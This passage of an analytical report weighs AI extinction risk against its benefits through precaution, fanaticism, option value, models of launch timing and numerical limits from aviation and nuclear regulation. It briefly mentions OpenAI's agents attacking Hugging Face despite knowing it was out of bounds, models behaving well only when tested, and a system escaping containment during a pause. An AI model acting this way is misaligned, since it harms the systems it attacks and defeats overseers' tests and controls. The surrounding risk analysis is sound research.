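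If extinction were infinitely bad, a 10 per cent chance of it would be no worse than a 1 in a billion chance, because any fraction of infinity is still infinity. Nobody would then have a reason to reduce the first risk to the second. The harm is also probably finite, though vast, because the Earth will not stay habitable forever. The case for treating ruin differently from other harms is stronger without the assumption that it is infinitely bad. It can rest on the facts that nobody would be left to correct the mistake and that small risks accumulate over many deployments.

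A rule that forbids any choice with some chance of ruin would forbid both building powerful AI and not building it, because giving it up also carries some chance of ruin. Sunstein called this problem "paralyzing". A world without powerful AI would still face pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, possibly with worse tools. Enforcing a ban could also require surveillance that a future dictator would find useful.

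One solution is to choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin, as Bostrom's maxipok rule recommends. But this requires comparing probabilities, and Taleb and his co-authors had hoped to decide without calculating any. The comparison should include only the ruin that a choice could prevent. As Nordhaus observed, if no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect policy.

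### A threshold of plausibility

Most defenders of precaution answer the objection that it leads to paralysis by ignoring dangers that are too far-fetched. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, reports that everyone who works on the principle seems to accept some such threshold, which one philosopher has called the "anti-paranoia requirement". For Hopster, a threat must first be credible, and only then does the size of the possible harm lower the amount of evidence needed for action. He sees no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G phone networks will damage people's health, so the fear doesn't justify precautions, however terrible the imagined harm. He adds that precautions should not do more harm than the threat they are meant to prevent.

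Taleb and his co-authors also have a threshold. They treat the risk from natural variation as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of small variations a day for three billion years. They do not extend this reasoning to genetically modified crops, which they want severely limited. Weitzman, who took tail risks just as seriously, used almost the same observation to dismiss the danger from these crops. He argued that nature has already tried endless combinations of genes, and that what survived will probably outcompete anything people design for their own purposes. Both sides agreed that ruin deserves special treatment, but they disagreed about whether the danger from these crops was real.

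The threshold for a credible threat is hard to set. Hopster gives the example of a climate model that shows an 18 per cent chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050. The model may be wrong, and anyone deciding whether the threat is credible has to combine that doubt with the 18 per cent. The philosopher David Resnik separates plausibility from probability altogether. He considers a threat plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, even if it is very unlikely.

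A threshold below which people may ignore dangers also softens the demand for certainty, because a developer only has to bring the risk under that level and need not show that it is zero. This turns the absolute prohibition into a risk limit, and somebody has to choose the number. The standard could still be very demanding in practice, since testing alone falls far short of showing that the risk of an AI takeover is below, say, 1 in a million. But an advocate of waiting who accepts a threshold can no longer object merely that disaster is possible.

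On Resnik's version, the burden of proof falls first on critics, who have to give a scientific reason for taking the danger seriously, and then on developers, who have to answer it. The fear of losing control of AI has much better support than the fear of 5G. Researchers have described how training can produce aims that nobody intended, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while recognising that the attack was out of bounds. This makes the fear hard to dismiss as fantasy, though a sceptic can still reasonably doubt that any of this leads to extinction.

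### The problem of fanaticism

Another objection to Bostrom's arithmetic is that any probability, however small, can dominate a decision if the stakes are large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who must choose between two charities. One would certainly prevent a death by distributing bed nets against malaria. The other studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. The second has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

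Most people find this conclusion hard to accept, and anyone with an extreme enough story about doom could use the same reasoning to demand almost any sacrifice. Several philosophers, including Bradley Monton, would ignore outcomes whose probability is low enough. Under that rule, the donor can buy the bed nets, and nobody has to take every imagined catastrophe seriously.

Discounting small probabilities also creates problems. People who ignore any risk below 1 in a million would give full weight to a 1 in 900,000 chance of extinction and none to a 1 in 1,100,000 chance, though no one could tell the two apart. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper says that people who reject fanaticism may need arbitrarily precise probabilities to know which option is best. AI forecasters are not close to providing those. Small risks also accumulate, so a long series of deployments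 could be dangerous even if each one fell below the threshold. A regulator who discounts small probabilities would therefore have to apply the threshold to the whole series.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every rule for weighing small probabilities against very large prizes has an unattractive consequence. Imagine someone with a guaranteed prize who can make a series of swaps, each of which makes the prize ten times as good but multiplies the chance of winning it by 0.99. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 2,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 540 million. A person who always accepts is reckless. A person who stops must at some point turn down a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which seems timid. The third option is to hold that each swap is an improvement but the whole series isn't, which means denying that if A is better than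 B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism as the least bad of these positions. A *Summary* of work by Christian Tarsney describes a middle position, in which either choice is permissible. None of this work has produced a rule for probabilities like 1 in 10²⁰ that most philosophers accept.

### When the chance is 1 or 10 per cent

The objection about fanaticism concerns probabilities so small that acting on them will almost certainly achieve nothing. It does not apply to a 1 per cent risk of extinction, let alone a 10 per cent one. People insure their houses against fires much less likely than 1 in 100. But intuition is a poor guide even to risks of 1 per cent. Wilkinson cites experiments in which many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than a risk-free one, and others in which people would pay nothing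 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

In Weitzman's model, which treats the loss as finite, people should give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe, if they value survival at 1,000 times a year's consumption. If *q* is the probability of catastrophe and *v* is the value of survival in years of consumption, the share worth giving up is *vq*/(1 + *vq*), which rises with the probability. Studies find a *v* of roughly 100 for one person's own life.

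| Chance of ruin | Share worth giving up if *v* is 100 | Share worth giving up if *v* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |

The model is too crude for its bottom row to be used as a budget. But it shows that a person can be almost indifferent to a 1 in a billion chance of extinction, without any special rule for discounting very small probabilities, and still think it worth an enormous sacrifice to avoid a 1 per cent chance.

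For people who find expected value too relaxed and maximin too strict, *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) offers an alternative that lets decision-makers give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. One version squares the probability of doing well. Suppose the present state of the world is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Under expected value, a project with a 1 per cent chance of extinction is worthwhile if success would raise the total above 101 (100/0.99). With the squared probability, success has to raise it above 102 (100/0.99²). For a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the thresholds are 111 and 123. In both cases, squaring roughly doubles the gain needed to justify the risk.

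Buchak allows that individuals may reasonably be bolder or more cautious than this with their own lives. But she argues that when we choose for others without knowing how much risk they would accept, we should presume they are as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. That fits AI developers well, whose decisions could affect billions of people who were never asked. She adds that attitudes to risk matter most in one-shot gambles, because good and bad results average out over a long series of small bets.

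Some decisions about AI can still fairly be called fanatical. Even if the total risk is 10 per cent, a donor whose gift would reduce it by one part in a trillion is in much the same position as Wilkinson's donor, and may prefer to buy bed nets. A government that could reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent by delaying a dangerous project is in a different position. Counting only people alive today, that reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation, before subtracting any harm from the delay.

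## How much risk could the benefits justify, and what is waiting worth?

Delaying a dangerous project also delays any good it would do. If powerful AI could cure diseases, some people it would have saved will die during the delay. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a risk such benefits could justify. They have also asked what people would gain by waiting, because even if the risk is worth taking, it may be better to take it later.

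### What waiting can buy

A landowner who builds on a wilderness cannot restore it if people later find that they value it highly, while one who waits can still build next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that this difference gives waiting a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The economist Claude Henry published much the same idea that year. This value is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

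Suppose an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. Deploying it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 500 for good if it is not. Waiting costs 10 of the gain. The expected values are:

- Deploy now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40
- Wait, learn the truth and deploy only if the system is safe: 0.9 × 90 = 81
- Wait, learn nothing and deploy anyway: 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 500 = 31

Deploying now passes a cost-benefit test because its expected net benefit of 40 is above zero, but it is still premature if waiting would show whether the system is safe. Waiting is better only because an unsafe deployment could then be cancelled. If waiting provides no new information, it only loses part of the benefit.

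Most real delays would give only partial information about whether a system is safe. If testers would catch a fraction *c* of unsafe systems and never reject a safe one, waiting is worth 31 + 50*c*. Waiting is then better than deploying now if they would catch more than 18 per cent of unsafe systems. Testers might miss even this low threshold if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them.

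Waiting also makes sense only if the loss would be permanent. If the developer could withdraw an unsafe system after losing only 50, deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50, or 85, and waiting would be a mistake even if it revealed for certain whether the system was safe. This is why developers can deploy most products and fix failures as they occur.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody built on the land. That assumption is debatable for AI, because some faults may appear only once a system is in use.

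### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and carries a yearly extinction risk *δ*. Running it for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). Society should stop when

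value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = *g*/*δ*

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If AI brings 10 per cent growth at a 1 per cent yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/*δ*, is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5. People already value a year of life at about six times their consumption, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

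The answer also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. If every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, which corresponds to 1 on the standard scale of risk aversion, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the cumulative risk of extinction reaches 33 per cent. At 2, the value Weitzman used for climate change, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a cumulative risk of 4 per cent. At that value, an average American already has six sevenths of the satisfaction that unlimited wealth could bring, so further growth can add little to justify the risk.

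Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble at launch. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
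| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, unlimited wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk of extinction, but longer lives raise it a lot. Extra years of life are measured in the same units as the years extinction would take away, and their value does not level off the way the value of money does. Justifying a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth.

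These figures compare launching now with never launching. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk. His model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though he acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. He later found an error in his code that had hidden some cases in which pausing is best.

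If AI is coming anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. In his model, spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Valuing an American life at the usual $10 million, he finds that the United States should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total. That would remove two thirds of the removable risk and lower the total risk of extinction to 0.67 per cent.

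That is about $13,000 per person a year, and it is hard to see how safety researchers could use so much money well. The figure for how much the money would reduce the risk is a guess. When Jones varied his assumptions at random over ten million runs, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it, but at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of them. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 per cent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

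### Adopting a little at a time

Society could also let AI into a few industries first and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculate how fast this should happen. In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it will take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using AI at that point will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt AI when

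extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × permanent loss

where *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive and *η* is the chance that the industry could not switch back. At the start, the three multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. Each quiet year is mildly good news. By Bayes' rule, *μ* falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 per cent after 40. The least dangerous industries should adopt first, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

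If AI improves faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years in the same example. This is partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more in the total, so a few years' delay matters less. The result reverses for industries where the possible damage is smaller than the output.

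Companies left to themselves will adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using AI could slow them down. Governments could also keep AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, while letting other industries decide whether to use it.

The model suits harms that stay within an industry, such as a school system that comes to depend on a tool that stops pupils from learning. It is much less suited to an AI that could seize power, since such an AI would also harm the industries that had waited. The model also assumes that the timing of the disaster doesn't depend on how much anyone uses AI, so society learns about it simply as time passes.

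The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to that last assumption, which he calls "lab learning", and replaces it with learning from use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

Suppose that in each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 3. Ignoring discounting, if society can reverse its choice, it should adopt AI everywhere at once so long as the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. If it expected to learn nothing from the first period, the limit would be 33 per cent. Between 33 and 50 per cent, society expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to learn whether the second will be safe.

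If adoption is irreversible, caution is justified again. Society should still adopt fully if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent, but at 30 per cent it should start with about 58 per cent of the economy. (Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft do not follow from its payoffs, so these figures were calculated from the payoffs.) In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing.

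This is good advice for misinformation, lost jobs and most of the other harms Gans has in mind, but it doesn't work for a critical try, because failure might leave no survivors to apply the lesson.

### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who did much to make extinction a serious subject, makes the most direct case against a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He deliberately considers only the interests of people alive now.

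He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a probability *x* that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

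Like Jones's figures, these compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. A longer wait makes the launch safer, but more people die before it. The table shows a selection of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the last column, people value each future year of life 3 per cent less than the year before.

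| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 1% a year, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | None |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 29 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 76 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when safety improves quickly, and if it improves very slowly, waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is extreme. Discounting the future favours waiting here because it reduces the value placed on the centuries of extra life that a successful launch would bring. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

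Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to a simple rule. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the rule says to launch at about 19 per cent. One more year of waiting would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die in that year, most of whom a launch would probably have saved.

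Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for a short delay. He gets it by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are not close to death, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the population a year. With a death rate of 1 per cent, to allow for the population ageing, his rule would allow a launch once the risk fell to about 8 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is then nearly nine years instead of eight months. This weakens the case for hurrying, though it doesn't refute the argument that people die because of delay.

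In a more detailed version, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. But a system capable enough to help with safety research might also be capable enough to escape, in which case the critical try would come during the pause.

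People also differ in how long they can wait. Someone who is old or gravely ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

### Whose lives count?

Readers discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong objected most strongly to its leaving out future generations. Several pointed out that people alive now care not only about their own lifespans but also about their children living happily and humanity continuing. Others noted that AI could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled it. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was one part of a complicated moral question, worth studying separately, and not his considered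 view. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström rejected the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

By a rough calculation, the case for delay depends heavily on whether future lives count. Waiting a year would lead to at most about 62 million more deaths, and that assumes a safe launch would have prevented every death. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's 2013 estimate count, a cut of 1 in 160 million is enough.

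Even then, waiting is risky, because something else might end humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from superintelligence against the risks people face without it. The launch rule is nearly the same, but the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replaces the death rate. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, an invented figure, and the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1 per cent. The table starts from a 20 per cent risk and leaves out discounting.

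| What waiting costs each year | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom's assumption) | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 1% of people die (closer to the real rate) | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |

If safety improves slowly, people who agree about the risk of AI can disagree by most of a century about when to launch it, only because they differ on whose lives to count. If the risk halves every year, the gap is less than five years. Faster safety research would settle much of the dispute without anyone changing their ethics. Nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling, or whether it is falling at all as models become more capable.

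Counting future people does not always favour caution. Jones finds that if AI brings unlimited wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future people are given more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer. But that result again compares launching now with never launching. If a later, safer launch would bring the same long lives, there is no case for accepting such a risk, because future generations would lose very little by the delay.

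Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. The case for caution therefore doesn't depend on giving enormous weight to the distant future. Shulman and Thornley also warn that arguments based on the interests of all possible future people would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, which democratic governments could not adopt as policy.

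### Could a delay become permanent?

Waiting preserves a choice only if people can still make it later. Bostrom worries that a short pause could become a lasting ban. He compares the launch to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can always put off for another minute. The people in charge might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so might their successors. He thinks competition would usually prevent such delays, but a single dominant developer or an international body could postpone the launch indefinitely.

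In the earlier example, where deploying now is worth 40 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 81, waiting is better unless the chance that it ends in a permanent ban worth nothing is above 51 per cent. If testers would catch only half of unsafe systems, that limit falls to 29 per cent. The risk that a ban might never end is therefore a serious drawback of waiting, particularly if little research takes place under the ban.

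But a ban is easier to reverse than an extinction, because survivors can repeal it, even if politics makes that difficult. For people who die before the repeal, though, the loss is as final as in any disaster. Better medicine would reduce that loss. In Bostrom's example, people who learn that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years might sensibly wait 50 years for a safer launch, because most of them could expect to live to see it.

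A delay can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computers and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in one dangerous leap when the pause ends. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause again when it matters. Some delays carry less of this risk. For example, a developer that is a few months ahead can use its lead to work on safety, and that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

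People could use test results to decide when to launch, instead of choosing a date in advance. In Bostrom's last model, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by a fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. Developers wait longer after failures and launch sooner after passes. These tests can identify a system with a very high risk, but one with a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone still passes nine times out of ten. The plan also requires developers to act on the results. Bostrom thinks that allowing deployment only once a system meets a safety standard might be better in theory than a ban, but that it could be hard to write the standard precisely enough.

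## What level of risk do safety rules accept?

Bostrom doubted that anyone could write a precise enough safety standard for AI. Regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have written precise numerical standards for other dangers. The numbers are easy to misread because they limit different things, such as how often an aircraft's systems fail or the chance that a particular person dies.

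### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for worse failures. Its guidance for makers of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), allows a failure that causes passengers some discomfort to happen about once in 1,000 flight-hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 flight-hours for a failure that causes distress and possibly injuries, and about once in 10 million for one that could kill a few people. For a catastrophic failure, which kills many people and normally destroys the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion flight-hours.

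That figure applies separately to each combination of faults that could cause a catastrophe. If an airliner had 100 such combinations, all exactly at the limit, the total risk would be 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. The hourly figure also supports a broader requirement that manufacturers show they do not expect a given failure to happen even once in the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type, so the rule limits cumulative risk, at least for one design.

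The FAA generally considers a calculated risk insufficient on its own, because the data and assumptions behind it are uncertain. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with very narrow exceptions. An AI developer that followed this rule could not depend entirely on the model being aligned. Containment would have to prevent disaster if the model turned out to be misaligned, and the model would have to be safe if containment failed. A superintelligence that could defeat any containment would break the rule, no matter how well it had behaved in tests.

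### The risk to one person

Britain's nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year apply to an individual's risk of death. They come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out when a risk is acceptable. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death from an activity is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. Between these limits, a company may go ahead only if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In practice, it has to keep adding precautions until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

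*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which the Office for Nuclear Regulation wrote for its inspectors, applies the same two figures to accidents at a nuclear site. The inspectors consider the person outside the site who is most at risk and add up that person's risk from every possible accident there.

Most activities are much safer than the upper limit requires. In the late 1990s, for example, the average person in Great Britain had a 1 in 1.5 million chance each year of dying in a gas accident. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite".

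A limit on individual risk doesn't change with the number of people exposed, so it is a poor guide to extinction risk. If an AI system had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be on the edge of the broadly acceptable zone, but the expected loss would be 8,000 deaths a year. Regulators would call the same individual risk tolerable for a factory whose accidents killed its neighbours one at a time.

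### Limits that tighten as deaths rise

HSE therefore has a second limit, for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate. Analysts plot such limits as a line on a graph of how often an accident might kill at least a given number of people. The line slopes downwards because larger accidents have to be rarer.

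ONR has a similar limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who die later from cancer.

| What the limit covers | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic type of failure in an aircraft (FAA) | About 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No separate figure |
| Death of one member of the public (HSE, ONR) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
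| Accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more (HSE) | 1 in 5,000 a year | No separate figure |
| Accidents at one nuclear site that kill 100 or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

How fast should the limit fall as deaths rise? The simplest answer is in proportion, so that an accident twice as deadly has to be half as likely. Extending HSE's figure in this way from 50 deaths to eight billion gives

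(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in a trillion a year. The expected loss at that limit is 0.01 deaths a year, the same as for the accident that kills 50.

The limit is far stricter if it falls more steeply as the number of deaths rises. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, a consultancy's guide, explains that regulators can use a steep slope to express a special aversion to mass deaths, and that their limits vary widely. If the limit fell with the square of the number of deaths, it would be about 1 in 10²⁰ a year for extinction. If it instead fell in simple proportion to deaths, starting from ONR's upper limit, it would be about 1 in 8 trillion.

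These figures are only illustrations. HSE based its limit on the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames in Essex, which ministers judged "just tolerable" after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE warns that the limit may not suit even burst dams or crushes at sports grounds. Extrapolating it to human extinction scales up one political judgement about those sites by a factor of 160 million. The extrapolation also treats extinction as a large number of separate deaths and ignores everything else that would be lost. Nobody could verify the extrapolated limit by testing, and it is about a thousand times lower than the natural risk from asteroids that defenders of the colliders cited.

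Even so, the extrapolation is a useful check on scale. If it were a million times too strict, the limit would still be about 1 in 800,000 a year. Dario Amodei's lower estimate of the risk from AI is 10 per cent. Spread over a decade, that is about 1 per cent a year, or 8,000 times the relaxed limit.

Existing practice is also less strict than the numerical criteria. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, states that current policy is not to force companies to reduce a risk that is a concern only because of how many people one accident could kill. It asks them to take low-cost precautions voluntarily and expects larger improvements when old plants are replaced. Waiting for replacement makes sense for a plant with a few decades left to run.

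### When a lower number is not enough

Regulators sometimes ban something instead of tightening a limit. In HSE's view, society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE has rarely banned anything on such grounds, and its examples of outright bans are modest: a potent carcinogen used in industry and certain lead glazes used in pottery.

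Nuclear regulators have a more developed version of the idea. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, keeps the numerical limits but adds that operators should "practically eliminate" accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactive material. A large release would require protective measures with no limit in time or area. An early release would reach people before protective measures could take effect. To meet this standard, an operator has to argue either that such an accident is physically impossible or that safety measures make it extremely unlikely, "with a high degree of confidence".

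Among these rules, a "large or early release" comes closest to irreversible failure, since it describes harm that lasts longer than the response or happens too quickly for it. The required confidence also matters, because a low estimate based on weak evidence would not pass. The draft also includes guidance for inspectors on cases where an operator wants to run a higher risk for a short time. The operator should consider how it could reverse the situation or regain control, and should not justify the risk only by the short duration. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

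An AI developer could borrow this approach without accepting one in a trillion or any other figure. It would first identify the failures that nobody could correct, then require a different standard of argument for them. That standard would be hard to meet without a theory like the one that ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

### Why AI companies set limits on ability

Most AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger required safeguards, rather than stating how much risk they will accept. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, describes thresholds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as signs that a model needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. It acknowledges that setting them is hard because AI is changing fast and its risks are poorly understood.

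*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of AI companies' risk thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. Magic, which builds coding models, describes a student-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing power who would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with the model's help. Meta starts from the outcome it wants to prevent, such as widespread fraud, and works back to the abilities that would make it possible.

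Companies have a good reason to prefer limits on a model's abilities, because these are much easier to check than limits on risk, although risk is closer to what people care about. A developer can test its own model's hacking ability today. To estimate risk, it would also need to know how many criminals will use the model, what they will attack, how good the defences are and how much damage each successful attack will do.

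The weakness appears after a model crosses the threshold, when the company adds safeguards and someone has to decide whether they are good enough. Without a stated limit on the remaining risk, there is no standard to judge them by. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified, which Kaplan and Garrick's extra category of unforeseen scenarios would cover.

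Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 54 per cent by copying its rivals' best practice on each point, so unsolved science does not fully explain the low scores.

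AI companies can copy only so much from older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article on discussions at the AI Action Summit, discusses aviation's one-in-a-billion standard under the heading "Beware the analogy". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the deeper reason. Since a 1975 American study of reactor safety, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. This works when they can list most of the ways a system might fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything and whose errors may look like correct answers.

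### The moving baseline

Some companies limit a model's marginal risk instead of its total risk. There is a sensible case for this. If criminals can already download a model that does the same thing, keeping a new one off the market protects nobody.

Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that use their competitors as a baseline could all lower their standards together. A fixed baseline avoids this. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks compares the harm with a world "without generative AI", so the contributions of earlier models still count.

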